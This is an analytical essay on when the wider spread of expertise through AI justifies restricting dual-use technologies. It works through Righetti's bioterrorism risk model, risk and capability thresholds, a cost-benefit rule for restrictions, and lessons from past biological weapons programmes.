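# Dual-use capability thresholds: when wider access to expertise justifies restricting a technology

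## Why scarce expertise has worked as a safeguard

A dual-use technology is one that people can use for both legitimate and harmful ends. Examples include kitchen knives, encryption, made-to-order DNA, nuclear reactors and general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI). Societies tolerate some misuse of most such technologies and punish the culprits afterwards, as Anderljung and Hazell point out in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023). Punishment is inadequate where one misuse could kill thousands, so governments restrict access to a handful of technologies beforehand. They have also relied on the expertise barrier, an informal safeguard that exists because few people have the skill to cause the worst harms. When a new technology gives more people that skill, for example in biochemistry or hacking, the barrier weakens, and someone has to decide whether to restrict the technology and at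 what point.

### The able and the willing

An attack needs someone who is both able and willing to carry it out. Few people are either, and far fewer are both. Suppose that in a hypothetical country, 10,000 people could build some weapon and one person in a million would want to use it. If skill and malice are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.01, or one person across a hundred such countries. If a technology raised the number of people with the skill to one million, the expected number would rise to one, even though the share of people who want to use the weapon had not changed. Real estimates need more terms, but they start from the same multiplication.

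This is why officials count the people who are allowed to handle dangerous pathogens. At a December 2008 hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, recorded in *World at Risk* (2010), Senator Susan Collins said that nearly 15,000 people in the United States, in about 400 research facilities, had permission to handle the most dangerous ones. People with this permission do not necessarily have the skill to make a weapon from a pathogen, so the figure is at best a rough guide to how many people could.

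The hearing was named after *World at Risk*, a report on weapons of mass destruction (WMD) that Congress had ordered from the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism. The commissioners also described bioterrorism in terms of motivation and capability, and thought that terrorists plainly had the motivation but still lacked the capability. Because the know-how was so hard to acquire, they worried less about terrorists learning biology than about the chance that "biologists will become terrorists". That ranking would no longer make sense if someone could teach the biology quickly.

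In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, worries about technology that quickly teaches people dangerous skills. He suspects that people who already have such skills are less likely to want to kill. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a career, a disciplined temperament and a lot to lose. If Amodei is right, the example of the invented country overstates the present danger, because would-be killers are rarer than one in a million among its 10,000 experts. Among the newcomers, the rate is roughly one in a million, so when the number of skilled people grows a hundredfold, the number who also want to kill grows by more than that.

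Many known terrorists were fairly well educated, which might seem to contradict Amodei's suspicion that able people are less likely to be malicious. He answers that if an attack demands high ability, the people who succeed at it will be able, whatever the link between ability and malice in the general population. His reasoning is sound, but it also means that the list of successful attackers cannot confirm his suspicion. His positive evidence comes from crimes that demand little ability, such as school shootings.

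Amodei himself raises a better objection, which is that disturbed people may lack the patience for months of work even with a tutor, and that mass murderers tend to copy whichever method is in fashion. A disease might also infect the attacker. Amodei calls this flimsy protection, since motives change and some ideologically driven terrorists plan for years, though he still doubts that an attack would happen as soon as one became widely possible. These factors reduce the number of people willing to attempt an attack, perhaps by a lot, but they give no reason to think that nobody would.

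Car theft is a much less serious example of how quickly the spread of a skill can matter. Many Hyundai and Kia cars sold in the United States lacked an electronic immobiliser, which stops an engine from starting without the right key. The weakness was years old, and until 2020 thieves took these cars about as often as any others. Then videos showing how to steal them spread on social media. By the second half of 2023, the rate of theft claims for the two brands was more than 11 times what it had been in early 2020 and more than 8 times the rate for other makes, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024).

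The videos taught people how to steal the cars, but they also made stealing them a fad, so they probably increased the number of people willing to do it as well as the number able to. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, expects AI laboratory assistants to have a similar effect, because if a feat looks more achievable, more groups may try it, and one of them may succeed.

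### What else an attacker needs

Stealing a car takes a few minutes and almost no equipment. Mass harm usually takes much more, and it helps to separate the requirements:

- **Information:** what to make or which flaw to attack, and by what steps.
- **Skill:** the judgement and the hands to carry the steps out. Part of it is tacit knowledge, know-how that people gain by practice or from colleagues and find hard to write down. How much protection it gives is in dispute.
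- **Materials:** a pathogen, a chemical ingredient, enriched uranium.
- **Equipment:** somewhere to work and something to work with.
- **Organisation:** people who can cooperate without giving the plan away. Sandbrink cites the difficulty of coordinating large teams in secret as a limit on the Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programmes.
- **Time:** often months, with the risk of discovery running throughout.

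When an attacker needs information, skill and materials, the chances of getting past each barrier multiply. Suppose lack of information stops nine in ten would-be attackers, lack of skill stops 99 in 100 of those who remain, and lack of materials stops half of the rest. One in 2,000 gets through. If everyone had the information, one in 200 would get through, and if everyone had the skill as well, one in two would. If nobody could get the materials, no attacker would get through in any of these cases.

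In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Carter Musheno makes the same point by comparing what an actor needs to cause harm to the rungs of a ladder. Each actor already has some rungs, such as money, staff or a laboratory, and AI adds others. The danger depends on which rungs are still missing. For example, someone who learns about uranium enrichment from an AI model may still have no centrifuges or uranium.

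The arithmetic above treats the barriers as separate, but they may not be. Better information can lead an attacker to a supplier, or to a route that needs less equipment. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says the distinctive danger of automated research systems is that one system may combine knowledge, planning, procurement and physical work, and so weaken several barriers at once. Tests seldom capture this combined effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that evaluators generally examine one tool at a time, which leaves it unclear whether they overestimate or underestimate the risk.

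The ladder also explains why researchers measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a tool than with what they already had, usually the internet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists such studies among its priorities for biological and chemical security, paired with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. Sandbrink describes an early exercise in which students without scientific training used chatbots for an hour and came away with worrying information about pandemic pathogens. No second group tried the same task with the internet alone, so the exercise could not show how much the chatbots had added beyond what a search engine would have found. Uplift also depends on the user. A novice, meaning a person without training in the task, may gain a great deal from an explanation that a professional has known for years.

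### Lowering the barrier and raising the ceiling

Besides letting more people do a known harm, a technology may let skilled people do a worse one. Sandbrink drew this distinction for AI in 2023. He argued that chatbots would mainly lower the barrier to entry by making existing knowledge easier to use. Biological design tools, which are AI systems trained on biological data to propose new proteins or organisms, would mainly raise the ceiling on how much harm an expert could do. Together, they might enable many more people to do that greater harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, keeps the distinction but treats the two kinds of system as less separate, since AI agents can now operate some of the specialised tools for a user.

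The two effects call for different rules because each makes a different kind of user dangerous. When a technology lowers the barrier, the dangerous user is a novice, who rarely has a professional reason to ask for detailed help with a dangerous pathogen. Checking who is asking can then remove much of the danger while hindering science only modestly.

When a technology increases what experts can do, the dangerous user is someone who already has credentials. In August 2008 the US Department of Justice named Bruce Ivins as the sender of the anthrax letters that had killed five people in 2001. Ivins died before prosecutors could charge him. He had worked for decades at the Army's biodefence laboratory and would have passed a check of qualifications. Rules for such users have to cover the work itself, through oversight of particular experiments or the logging and human review that the Frontier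 Model Forum suggests for higher-risk tasks.

Technology that improves biological weapons can also make governments more interested in them. Sandbrink notes that the United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans because they had a short shelf life and might harm friendly troops. More predictable weapons would weaken that reasoning, and licensing cannot deny a state access to the technology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a continuing debate over whether AI mainly makes existing experts more efficient or mainly enables novices.

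### Why biology and hacking differ

Biological work requires someone to obtain living material, keep it alive in a laboratory, wait days for a result and then work out why the attempt failed. Hacking is done wholly on computers, and the hacker usually finds out within seconds whether a program runs. CSIS says AI has advanced faster in hacking than in the life sciences partly because developers can most easily train models on skills that are easy to check, and because the models can then act directly on code and networks.

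Software is also easier to copy than laboratory skill. A biologist who masters a technique has trained only one person, while a hacker who finishes a tool can send it to thousands of people who could never have written it. This difference affects controllability, the extent to which a restriction can keep a technology from the people it targets. Physical materials pass through suppliers who can refuse an order, so both Sandbrink and CSIS emphasize screening DNA orders, the step at which a digital design becomes a physical substance. Software has fewer points at which someone can refuse access.

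The skills attackers use to find flaws in software also help its owners find and patch them. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that a defender might eventually become invulnerable, if flawless code is possible at all. Amodei argues that biological attacks are harder to defend against because a contagious agent spreads on its own, while detection, vaccination and treatment must be organised across huge numbers of people. He adds that cyberattacks are much less likely to kill.

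Patches take time to spread, though. Hyundai and Kia began offering a software fix in February 2023. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) links the fix to 46% fewer theft claims, but only 41% of the eligible Hyundais had it by December 2024. Vandalism claims were 50% higher on the upgraded cars, perhaps because thieves broke in before discovering that the engine would not start.

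Restricting a hacking capability may be worthwhile for a few months while defenders use it to repair their systems, but the restriction does harm if it shuts them out too. In biology, there may be no repair to wait for, so a restriction may have to last much longer.

### Triggers and consequences

A threshold sets a line and what the rules require once a technology or its user crosses it. The mildest rules require a developer or laboratory to report what it is doing. Stricter rules may require safety tests or a licence. Tiered access gives vetted users capabilities that the general public cannot use. The strictest rules prohibit the technology, as with chemical weapons.

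The choice of consequence can matter as much as the position of the line. Anderljung and Hazell offer a way to weigh it, by multiplying two ratios:

*Value ratio* = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

*Targetedness ratio* = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught by mistake) × (effect on the misuses caught ÷ effect on the uses caught)

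If the product of the value ratio and the targetedness is above one, the restriction prevents more harm than it loses in benefits. Suppose there is one misuse for every million uses, and a misuse does 100,000 times as much harm as an ordinary use does good. The value ratio is 0.1. A total ban stops misuse and legitimate use equally, so its targetedness is 1, the product is 0.1, and the lost benefits are ten times the harm prevented. A check on users that stops half the misuses and blocks one legitimate use in a hundred has a targetedness of 50. The product is 5, so the check prevents five times as much harm as it loses in benefits. Anderljung and Hazell favour restricting capabilities where the harm is large, where later remedies such as policing fall short, and where a targeted restriction exists.

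A **capability threshold** is one kind of trigger for a safeguard or restriction: a stated level of ability in a technology. For example, many countries treat an electric bicycle as a motor vehicle, and require the corresponding paperwork, if its motor can drive it beyond a set speed.

A **proxy threshold** is based on something easy to measure rather than on the danger itself. With the drink-driving limit, for example, the danger is bad driving, but police measure alcohol, which is quick to test and hard to dispute, even though some people drive badly below the limit. Chemical quantities, encryption key length and the computing power used to train an AI model have all served as proxies.

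A **risk threshold** is a stated limit on expected harm, which is likelihood times severity. Under US aviation guidance, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung report in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable if it is above one in 10,000 per plant, and broadly acceptable if it is below one in a million. Between those levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

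Risk thresholds are the most principled of these because they are defined by what people care about. They are also the hardest to apply to deliberate attacks, which are too rare to provide failure rates like those aircraft engineers use. For AI, Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using computing power only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. They say developers should decide how much risk is too much, model how a capability could lead to harm, use the results to help set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on those thresholds.

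Even a well-placed threshold may not settle who gets the technology once a developer has crossed it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) criticises existing AI thresholds because they prescribe what developers must do but give little guidance on which users may have the capability. Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting early thresholds had mostly asked whether a capability could lead to mass harm, and much less how likely it was to do so. Such thresholds can be too strict because they ignore the other barriers that might have stopped an attacker anyway.

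## Estimating risk from the number of people who could cause harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considers an extreme case of multiplying able people by willing people, in which almost anyone could build an atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had needed only some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have tried to keep the method secret, but other physicists would soon have discovered it. Governments might then have closed physics departments and confiscated glass and batteries. Bostrom expects that people would have destroyed many cities anyway, out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what would happen.

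The danger in this "easy nukes" world comes from the number of people who could each destroy a city, since nobody could wreck civilisation alone. Bostrom thinks it plausible that hundreds would destroy one. He calls the people who would do such things, even if they suffered greatly for it, the "apocalyptic residual". A technology creates what he calls a Type-1 vulnerability if it is so easy to use, and so destructive, that this small minority would almost certainly devastate civilisation. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population.

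A technology can reach that point by being very easy to use or by being very destructive. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably survive in that world. If the same team could instead spend the year making a biological agent that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years, because only one team would have to succeed. The two tasks are equally hard, so a threshold based only on difficulty would not distinguish between them.

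Bostrom leaves open whether any such technology could be invented, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel sure that none could. His argument shows that widespread ability to cause harm could be enough for catastrophe, but not how close a particular technology comes to that point.

### Many weak attackers or a few strong ones

Unlike people in the easy nukes world, real people differ in their ability to cause harm. A few have a lot of skill and money, and many have little of either. Sandberg and Nelson (2020) asked which of these groups society should worry about more, and modeled an attack as a series of steps that the attacker must complete in order.

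The number of steps in an attack affects whether more experts or more novices succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 experts each have an 80% chance of completing any given step, and 100,000 novices each have a 20% chance. With six steps, about 26 experts and six novices would complete the attack. With five, the groups would be about even, at 33 and 32. With three, 51 experts and 800 novices would succeed.

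A tool that removes a few of the steps needed to cause harm can change who is most dangerous as well as how many dangerous people there are. Checks on professionals make sense when causing harm takes many steps, but when it takes only a few, most of the danger comes from people those checks don't cover.

### Righetti's model, term by term

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, puts real estimates into a chain of this kind. Luca Righetti works at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy. He considers one scenario, in which up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, make a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The sum is:

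*Expected deaths a year* = people × share able to make the virus × share who get past the practical obstacles × share who try that year × chance of an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

To estimate the number of people, Righetti started from American graduation figures, subtracted those who could not afford a small laboratory, allowed for skills fading over time, and scaled the result up to the world. This gave about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and 200 million others.

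The **share able** is the share of each group who could make a virus about as complex as influenza in a working laboratory if nobody interfered. Righetti settled on 20% of the biologists, 1% of the STEM graduates and 0.05% of everyone else. Some of the experts he interviewed thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their own specialism, while others thought most novices could succeed with online courses. Righetti knew of no public study that had tested novices in a laboratory, though such trials now exist.

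Ability also depends on patience. Drawing on past terrorist plots, a survey of forecasters and everyday comparisons such as diets and New Year's resolutions, Righetti concluded that roughly half of would-be attackers give up each time the required effort doubles. Of those willing to put in one month, about 32% would last three months and 8% would last a year. If an AI model let novices do a year's work in three months, about four times as many people would therefore persist long enough to finish. Risk can rise substantially even if the final success rate improves only modestly, because most potential attackers would otherwise have given up before finishing.

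**Share who get past the practical obstacles.** An attacker has to obtain DNA that many suppliers screen, run a laboratory without attracting attention, and release the virus. Righetti's chapter on the subject estimates that 65% of the biologists and 26% of the novices would get past these obstacles. The summary table mislabels these figures as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". One of his comparisons is a database of terrorist attempts in which 10 of 48 individuals who sought biological agents obtained them. He set the novices' rate a little higher because anyone who has already managed the laboratory work is probably unusually capable.

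Righetti estimates the share of people who would try to make an epidemic weapon in a given year, counting anyone who would put at least a month of effort into it. He puts the rate at 0.3 per million biologists, 0.03 per million STEM graduates and 0.01 per million others. His evidence includes past attempts to get biological weapons, plots to assassinate American presidents, and the number of people whose beliefs might justify causing an epidemic.

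He gives biologists the highest rate because they know the option exists and have a better chance of success. Amodei suspects the opposite, that highly trained people are less likely to want to kill. Four of Righetti's reviewers thought technical training went with less radicalisation, and two thought it went with more.

Righetti estimates the chance of an epidemic by multiplying a 40% chance that some known virus design could cause one, a 50% chance that the attacker identifies that design, and an 80% chance that the virus then spreads. The product is 16%, which he gives as about 20%.

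No one has ever deliberately caused an epidemic on this scale, so Righetti bases his estimate of deaths on natural ones. He takes an average of 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million.

He then repeated the calculation 100,000 times, drawing each input at random from its plausible range. The median result was a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic each year, with 90% of results between 0.02% and 1.4%. Median expected deaths were 2,000 a year, with a range from 146 to 35,000.

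### What changes when AI helps

Righetti's main AI scenario starts from two worrying test results. In one test, a randomised trial, AI raises by ten percentage points the share of STEM graduates who can make such a virus within three months. In the other, AI helps STEM graduates write attack plans that a panel of security specialists rates as satisfactory.

He raises the share able to make the virus from 20% to 40% for biologists, from 1% to 11% for STEM graduates, and to 1% for everyone else. He also doubles the share of non-biologists who try, because an attack is more tempting when it looks likely to work. He leaves the practical obstacles unchanged because he assumes that AI's help with planning would be roughly offset by the lower average ability of the people who could make the virus only with AI.

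The number of people who could carry out an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1.0% (range 0.15% to 13%), and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year (range 1,200 to 305,000).

Righetti's inputs allow the increase to be divided among the three groups, though he does not do this himself. For STEM graduates in the AI scenario, for example, the calculation is 20 million × 11% × 26% × 0.06 per million × 20%, or about 0.69% a year.

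| Group | Annual chance of an epidemic now | With AI | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with doctorates | 0.117% | 0.234% | 12% |
| STEM graduates | 0.031% | 0.686% | 67% |
| Everyone else | 0.005% | 0.208% | 21% |
| Total | 0.153% | 1.128% | 100% |

At present, about three quarters of the risk comes from the biologists, who make up fewer than one in a thousand of the people counted. With AI, most of it comes from STEM graduates. The same reversal occurs in the invented chain of steps, for the same reason.

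A laboratory trial would measure only part of this increase. If AI raised the success rate of STEM graduates by ten percentage points and changed nothing else, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 0.47%. The rest of the increase, to 1.13%, depends on Righetti's assumptions that AI would also help the other groups and that more people would try. Without the extra attempts, the annual chance would be 0.68%. Some reviewers declined to raise the number of attempts, and one called doing so too speculative.

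The baseline rate of attempts matters even more. In an appendix, Righetti's best guess is that one person in a billion would make an attempt each year, about 30 times lower than the rate he uses for STEM graduates in the model. If that figure replaced the rates for both STEM graduates and everyone else, and still doubled with AI, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise by only 0.16 percentage points instead of nearly one. Biologists would account for about three quarters of that increase. The conclusion that novices are the main source of danger therefore depends heavily on how many of them would try, which is what researchers know least about.

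### Why the figures do not multiply out

The chances in the table are close to Righetti's 0.15% and 1.05%, but multiplying the table's chances by 2.5 million gives about 3,800 deaths a year now and 28,000 with AI, roughly double his headline figures of 2,000 and 14,000. The main reason is that he reports the median of his simulations, while 2.5 million is an average that rare, enormous epidemics pull upwards. Adding up harm over many years requires the average, so on Righetti's own inputs, his headline figures are probably too low as estimates of *expected* deaths.

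Some smaller differences are due to rounding. The share of novices who get past the practical obstacles is 33% in one version of the summary table and 26% in the detailed chapter. The share of untrained people able to make the virus is 0.1% in that version and 0.05% in the chapter. The chapter's prose also mentions a 50% success rate against the practical obstacles, which matches neither table.

In Righetti's second scenario, AI also helps people find new viruses. The number of capable people stays at 981,000, but he raises the chance of an epidemic after a release to 30% and the average death toll to 10 million. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only a little further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths jump to 52,000. Most of the harm in this case comes from people being able to do more than experts can now, so counting the people who can match today's experts would miss it.

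### What other forecasters think

Six subject specialists and five superforecasters (forecasters with unusually good records) reviewed Righetti's work and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% (range 0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%). Their median for expected deaths rose from 2,000 (100 to 68,000) to 8,000 (550 to 250,000). The specialists alone estimated a much smaller rise in expected deaths, from 5,000 to 7,000.

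Given the ranges, these medians are only a little lower than Righetti's. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers had read his draft before they answered. Some individuals also disagreed so much that their ranges did not overlap.

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran a larger survey of 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters. It did not show them Righetti's estimates, which could have biased their answers. On the question most comparable to his, their median estimate of the annual risk was about 0.3%, rising to about 2% if AI gave substantial help. Righetti suspects that their baseline was higher than his partly because they also counted laboratory accidents.

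The survey also helps estimate how much safeguards outside AI could reduce risk. The median specialist thought that only 10% of STEM graduates could obtain the DNA for a dangerous virus even if the law did not require suppliers to screen orders. Mandatory screening could reduce that further. If it cut the share of able non-biologists who get past the practical obstacles from 26% to 2.6%, the annual chance of an epidemic in Righetti's AI scenario would fall from 1.13% to 0.32%, without any change in the AI's capabilities. Most of the remaining risk would come from biologists, who can give a supplier a plausible reason for an order.

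Experts do not have a strong forecasting record in this field. Specialists in the 2005 Lugar survey estimated a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. Insurgents in Iraq set off bombs containing chlorine in 2007, so the forecast came true under a loose definition of an attack, but not under one that requires mass casualties. Even a clear miss would prove little, because an event with a 50% chance fails to happen half the time. The survey is better evidence that forecasters need to define the event they are predicting than that they exaggerate its likelihood.

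### A rule for deciding

An estimate of risk is not yet a reason to restrict anything. A restriction is worth having if:

*share of the harm prevented × added harm* > *lost legitimate use + cost of enforcement*

Anderljung and Hazell make much the same comparison with their ratios but leave out enforcement. Bostrom's imaginary world shows why enforcement should be included. A government there that wanted to stop people from building bombs out of glass and batteries would have to search homes and watch everyone. He thinks people would accept a great deal of surveillance to avoid losing cities. They would be much less willing to accept it to slightly reduce a risk that was already small.

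Righetti values the added harm in his main scenario at about $100 billion a year, with a range from $10 billion to $1 trillion. He gets the central figure by multiplying 12,000 extra deaths by $8.75 million, an American government figure for how much it is worth spending to prevent one death. At $3 million a death, which he considers defensible for the world as a whole, the central figure would be $36 billion. The 12,000 deaths would also meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

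A restriction that prevents half of the $100 billion in added harm is worth imposing if lost use and enforcement cost up to $50 billion a year. If it prevents only a tenth, because most attackers switch to another AI model, the limit is $10 billion. At the low end of Righetti's range, where the added harm is $10 billion, the limits fall to $5 billion and $1 billion.

One hypothetical policy filters out detailed questions about dangerous viruses and costs $500 million a year, including the time that legitimate researchers lose. It passes in all four cases. Another withholds a generally useful AI model from the public, at a cost of $30 billion a year. It passes only if the harm is near the central estimate and the policy prevents at least 30% of it. At the low end of the estimates, it fails even if it prevents all of the harm.

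This sum should count only the harm that access to the restricted technology adds. If attackers can already get the same help from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, restricting another model of equal ability prevents very little harm. A restriction may therefore stop being worthwhile within months if such a model is released. Losing legitimate uses can also lead to deaths, for example if the restriction slows vaccine research.

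### When a sharp line makes sense

The rule can give different answers as a technology improves, and the kind of threshold that is useful depends on how harm increases with the technology's ability. Suppose most novices lack the same one skill, and all the other barriers are already low. Harm then changes little until a tool can teach that skill, when it jumps because many people can succeed at once. A regulator has good reason to put a sharp threshold just below that level of ability.

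If harm rises smoothly, there is no natural place to set a threshold. In Righetti's model, each extra percentage point of success among STEM graduates adds about 0.03 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic, if nothing else changes. A threshold of ten points would restrict an AI model that raises success by eleven points but not one that raises it by nine, even though the second is nearly as dangerous.

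A threshold can still be useful because companies need to know in advance when to act, but it makes more sense to tighten safeguards in several steps than to rely on one number. The steps should also account for barriers weakening together. When Righetti raised only the laboratory success rate of STEM graduates, to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When he also raised the share who make an attempt, to one in a million, expected deaths exceeded 100,000 a year. A tool that weakens several barriers at once can therefore cause a nearly sudden increase in risk, even if each barrier weakens gradually.

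A regulator could also set the limit on risk itself and work backwards to the increase in capability it allows. Suppose the regulator would tolerate an extra 0.1 percentage points in the annual chance of an epidemic. On Righetti's figures, AI could raise the success rate of STEM graduates by about three percentage points before reaching that limit. If the graduates' rate of attempts also doubled, AI could raise their success rate by only about one point. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds in this way.

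They see several advantages in stating a limit on risk. A company that has committed to a limit finds it harder to decide, once a product is finished, that whatever risk the product carries must be acceptable. The company also has to act on its risk estimates, and can spend its safety budget more consistently across different dangers. Because the limit applies to the outcome, the company can replace a safeguard when a better one becomes available.

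Koessler and colleagues raise several objections to risk thresholds. Risk estimates for AI are highly unreliable, and a company that must stay below a limit has a reason to produce low ones. The benefits of general-purpose technology are also hard to weigh, and somebody has to decide how much harm is worth accepting for them. Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without settling them, and that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to choose the limits. The unreliability of the estimates is a good reason not to treat a result just under the limit as safe, but a weaker reason to have no limit, since a company that releases a model accepts some level of risk even if it never states how much.

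### Are the numbers too uncertain to use?

The uncertainty grows with each term. Estimates from Righetti's reviewers spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of people able to cause harm, about 100 for the chance of an epidemic, and about 1,000 for expected deaths. More modelling will not necessarily help. Righetti points out that two earlier researchers, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism from similar models.

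Whether this uncertainty matters depends on the decision. The hypothetical $500 million filter is worthwhile at both ends of Righetti's range, and would still be worthwhile if the lower rate of attempts in his appendix cut the added harm to about $16 billion a year, so more precise numbers would not change that choice. The $30 billion restriction is clearly not worthwhile at the low end, but it is well worth its cost at $1 trillion, where preventing even a tenth of the harm would be worth $100 billion. Uncertainty is therefore a much stronger reason against broad, expensive restrictions than against cheap, targeted ones.

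The estimates may also be wrong in ways their ranges do not cover. People who multiply many probabilities tend to get a result that is too low, because they forget that someone who has passed one hard step is more likely to pass the next. Righetti warned his reviewers about this. His scenario also leaves out larger groups, states, and weapons that do not spread from person to person, so he regards the estimates as closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

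Breaking the risk into terms at least shows which evidence would help. Laboratory trials can improve estimates of the share of people who are able to cause harm, and test orders to DNA suppliers can improve estimates of the share who would get past screening. The number who would try is much harder to estimate. Righetti thinks governments may be able to estimate it better using private information about foiled plots, which public databases often miss.

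The economist Robin Hanson's objection is more basic. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, his reply to Bostrom on the blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more damage over time, whether with guns, germs, planes or computer hacking. He also worries that very unlikely, extreme cases lead to bad policy, as they do in law.

For epidemics, the lack of a trend is weak evidence that the danger isn't growing. On Righetti's inputs, the chance that a lone attacker successfully releases a virus is about 0.8% a year now and 5.6% in the AI scenario. The chance of going ten years without such an attack would be 93% at the present rate and 57% at the higher one. A sevenfold increase in danger could therefore easily go unnoticed for a decade, and a government that waited for a trend would be waiting for several attacks. Hanson's demand for a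 trend is fair for hacking, which is common enough that losses should eventually rise if more people are becoming able to do serious damage.

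## What past weapons programmes and attacks show about expertise

Righetti had to estimate how many people could make a dangerous virus, and the experts he consulted disagreed widely. The history of biological weapons is another source of evidence. Several governments and one religious group tried to make such weapons, with far more money than a five-person team is likely to have, and most got much less than they had paid for. Scholars disagree about how far a lack of skill explains this and whether a lack of skill would still hold an attacker back.

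### Five biological weapons programmes

The best-known case for skill as the main obstacle comes from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation at George Mason University. With a colleague, she interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists, technicians and managers. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argued that information and trained people are not enough to produce a weapon, because success also depends on how a programme organises and manages them. Her 2014 book of the same name compares five programmes:

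| Programme | Time and money | Result | What got in the way of skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years, $35 billion | Weapons based on several known agents, but none based on engineered ones | Scattered sites, secrecy, political interference |
| United States | 27 years, $700 million | A small arsenal of bombs that the military did not much want | Repeated reorganisation, unsteady support, about a dozen agencies with a say |
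| Iraq | 20 years, over $80 million in the last five | Bombs that would have destroyed most of their contents | Loyalists in place of scientists, punishment for failure |
| South Africa | 12 years, over $30 million | Poisons for assassinations | Loyal but unqualified managers, a director who enriched himself |
| Aum Shinrikyo (Japanese religious group) | 6 years, about $10 million | No working biological weapon | Almost no relevant training, fear of the police |

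The figures are rough, but the Soviet Union spent about 50 times as much as the United States and clearly did not get proportionate results. In a discussion of the book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that by the 1960s the Soviet programme, despite a 20-year head start, had achieved about as much as the American one.

She first explains that enriched uranium behaves the same way in any building, while bacteria and viruses are alive, and small differences in water, equipment or handling can spoil them. Staff have to learn by trial and error, and what they learn about one organism helps little with the next, so a programme that fails with one and switches to another may have to start again.

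The Soviet anthrax weapon is Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's best example of how much written instructions can leave out. Scientists at a Russian institute designed the weapon, then sent a sample and about 400 pages of documents to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. She says in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, that the plant's staff tried for two years to make it and failed. Even after the designers came to work beside them, it took three more years. The weapon they produced differed from the original because they had to adapt the process to the plant.

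Even leading scientists needed years to learn weapons work. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union staffed a new institute, Vector, with accomplished virologists, who spent about five years training with weapons scientists from another facility. Veterans of the American programme, who had started with nobody to teach them, told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they had needed about two decades.

The comparison is loose, since the Soviet group began about 30 years later and knew more biology. Still, it suggests that a good teacher saves a lot of time. This supports her argument that documents are not enough, but it also suggests that technology could weaken the expertise barrier by doing part of the teacher's job.

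Secrecy makes teaching harder. People pick up tacit knowledge by working side by side, often for months, but a secret programme has to keep its staff apart and tell each of them as little as possible, so someone who is stuck may not know that a colleague has already solved the problem. Leaders also choose people they trust over people who know the work; in South Africa, a dentist ran one of the facilities. Harsh punishment in the Soviet, Iraqi and Aum programmes encouraged staff to make up results.

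Whether these programmes failed depends on what they were for. Jacques Hymans, who reviewed the book, objects that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley never clearly defines success. South Africa wanted poisons to kill individuals, and death squads used the ones it made. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Hymans says the leak might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown towards the town, yet the book treats the Soviet anthrax weapon as unfinished until years later.

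She replies that she meant a weapon that can be delivered to cause mass casualties. By that standard, the Americans and Soviets succeeded and the other three did not. Sverdlovsk was an accident with an agent still under development. Her definition is reasonable for studying military programmes but less useful for judging terrorism, because armies reject weapons that spoil in storage or endanger their own troops, while a terrorist may tolerate both. Some of the apparent technical failures in the American record were failures to meet military requirements.

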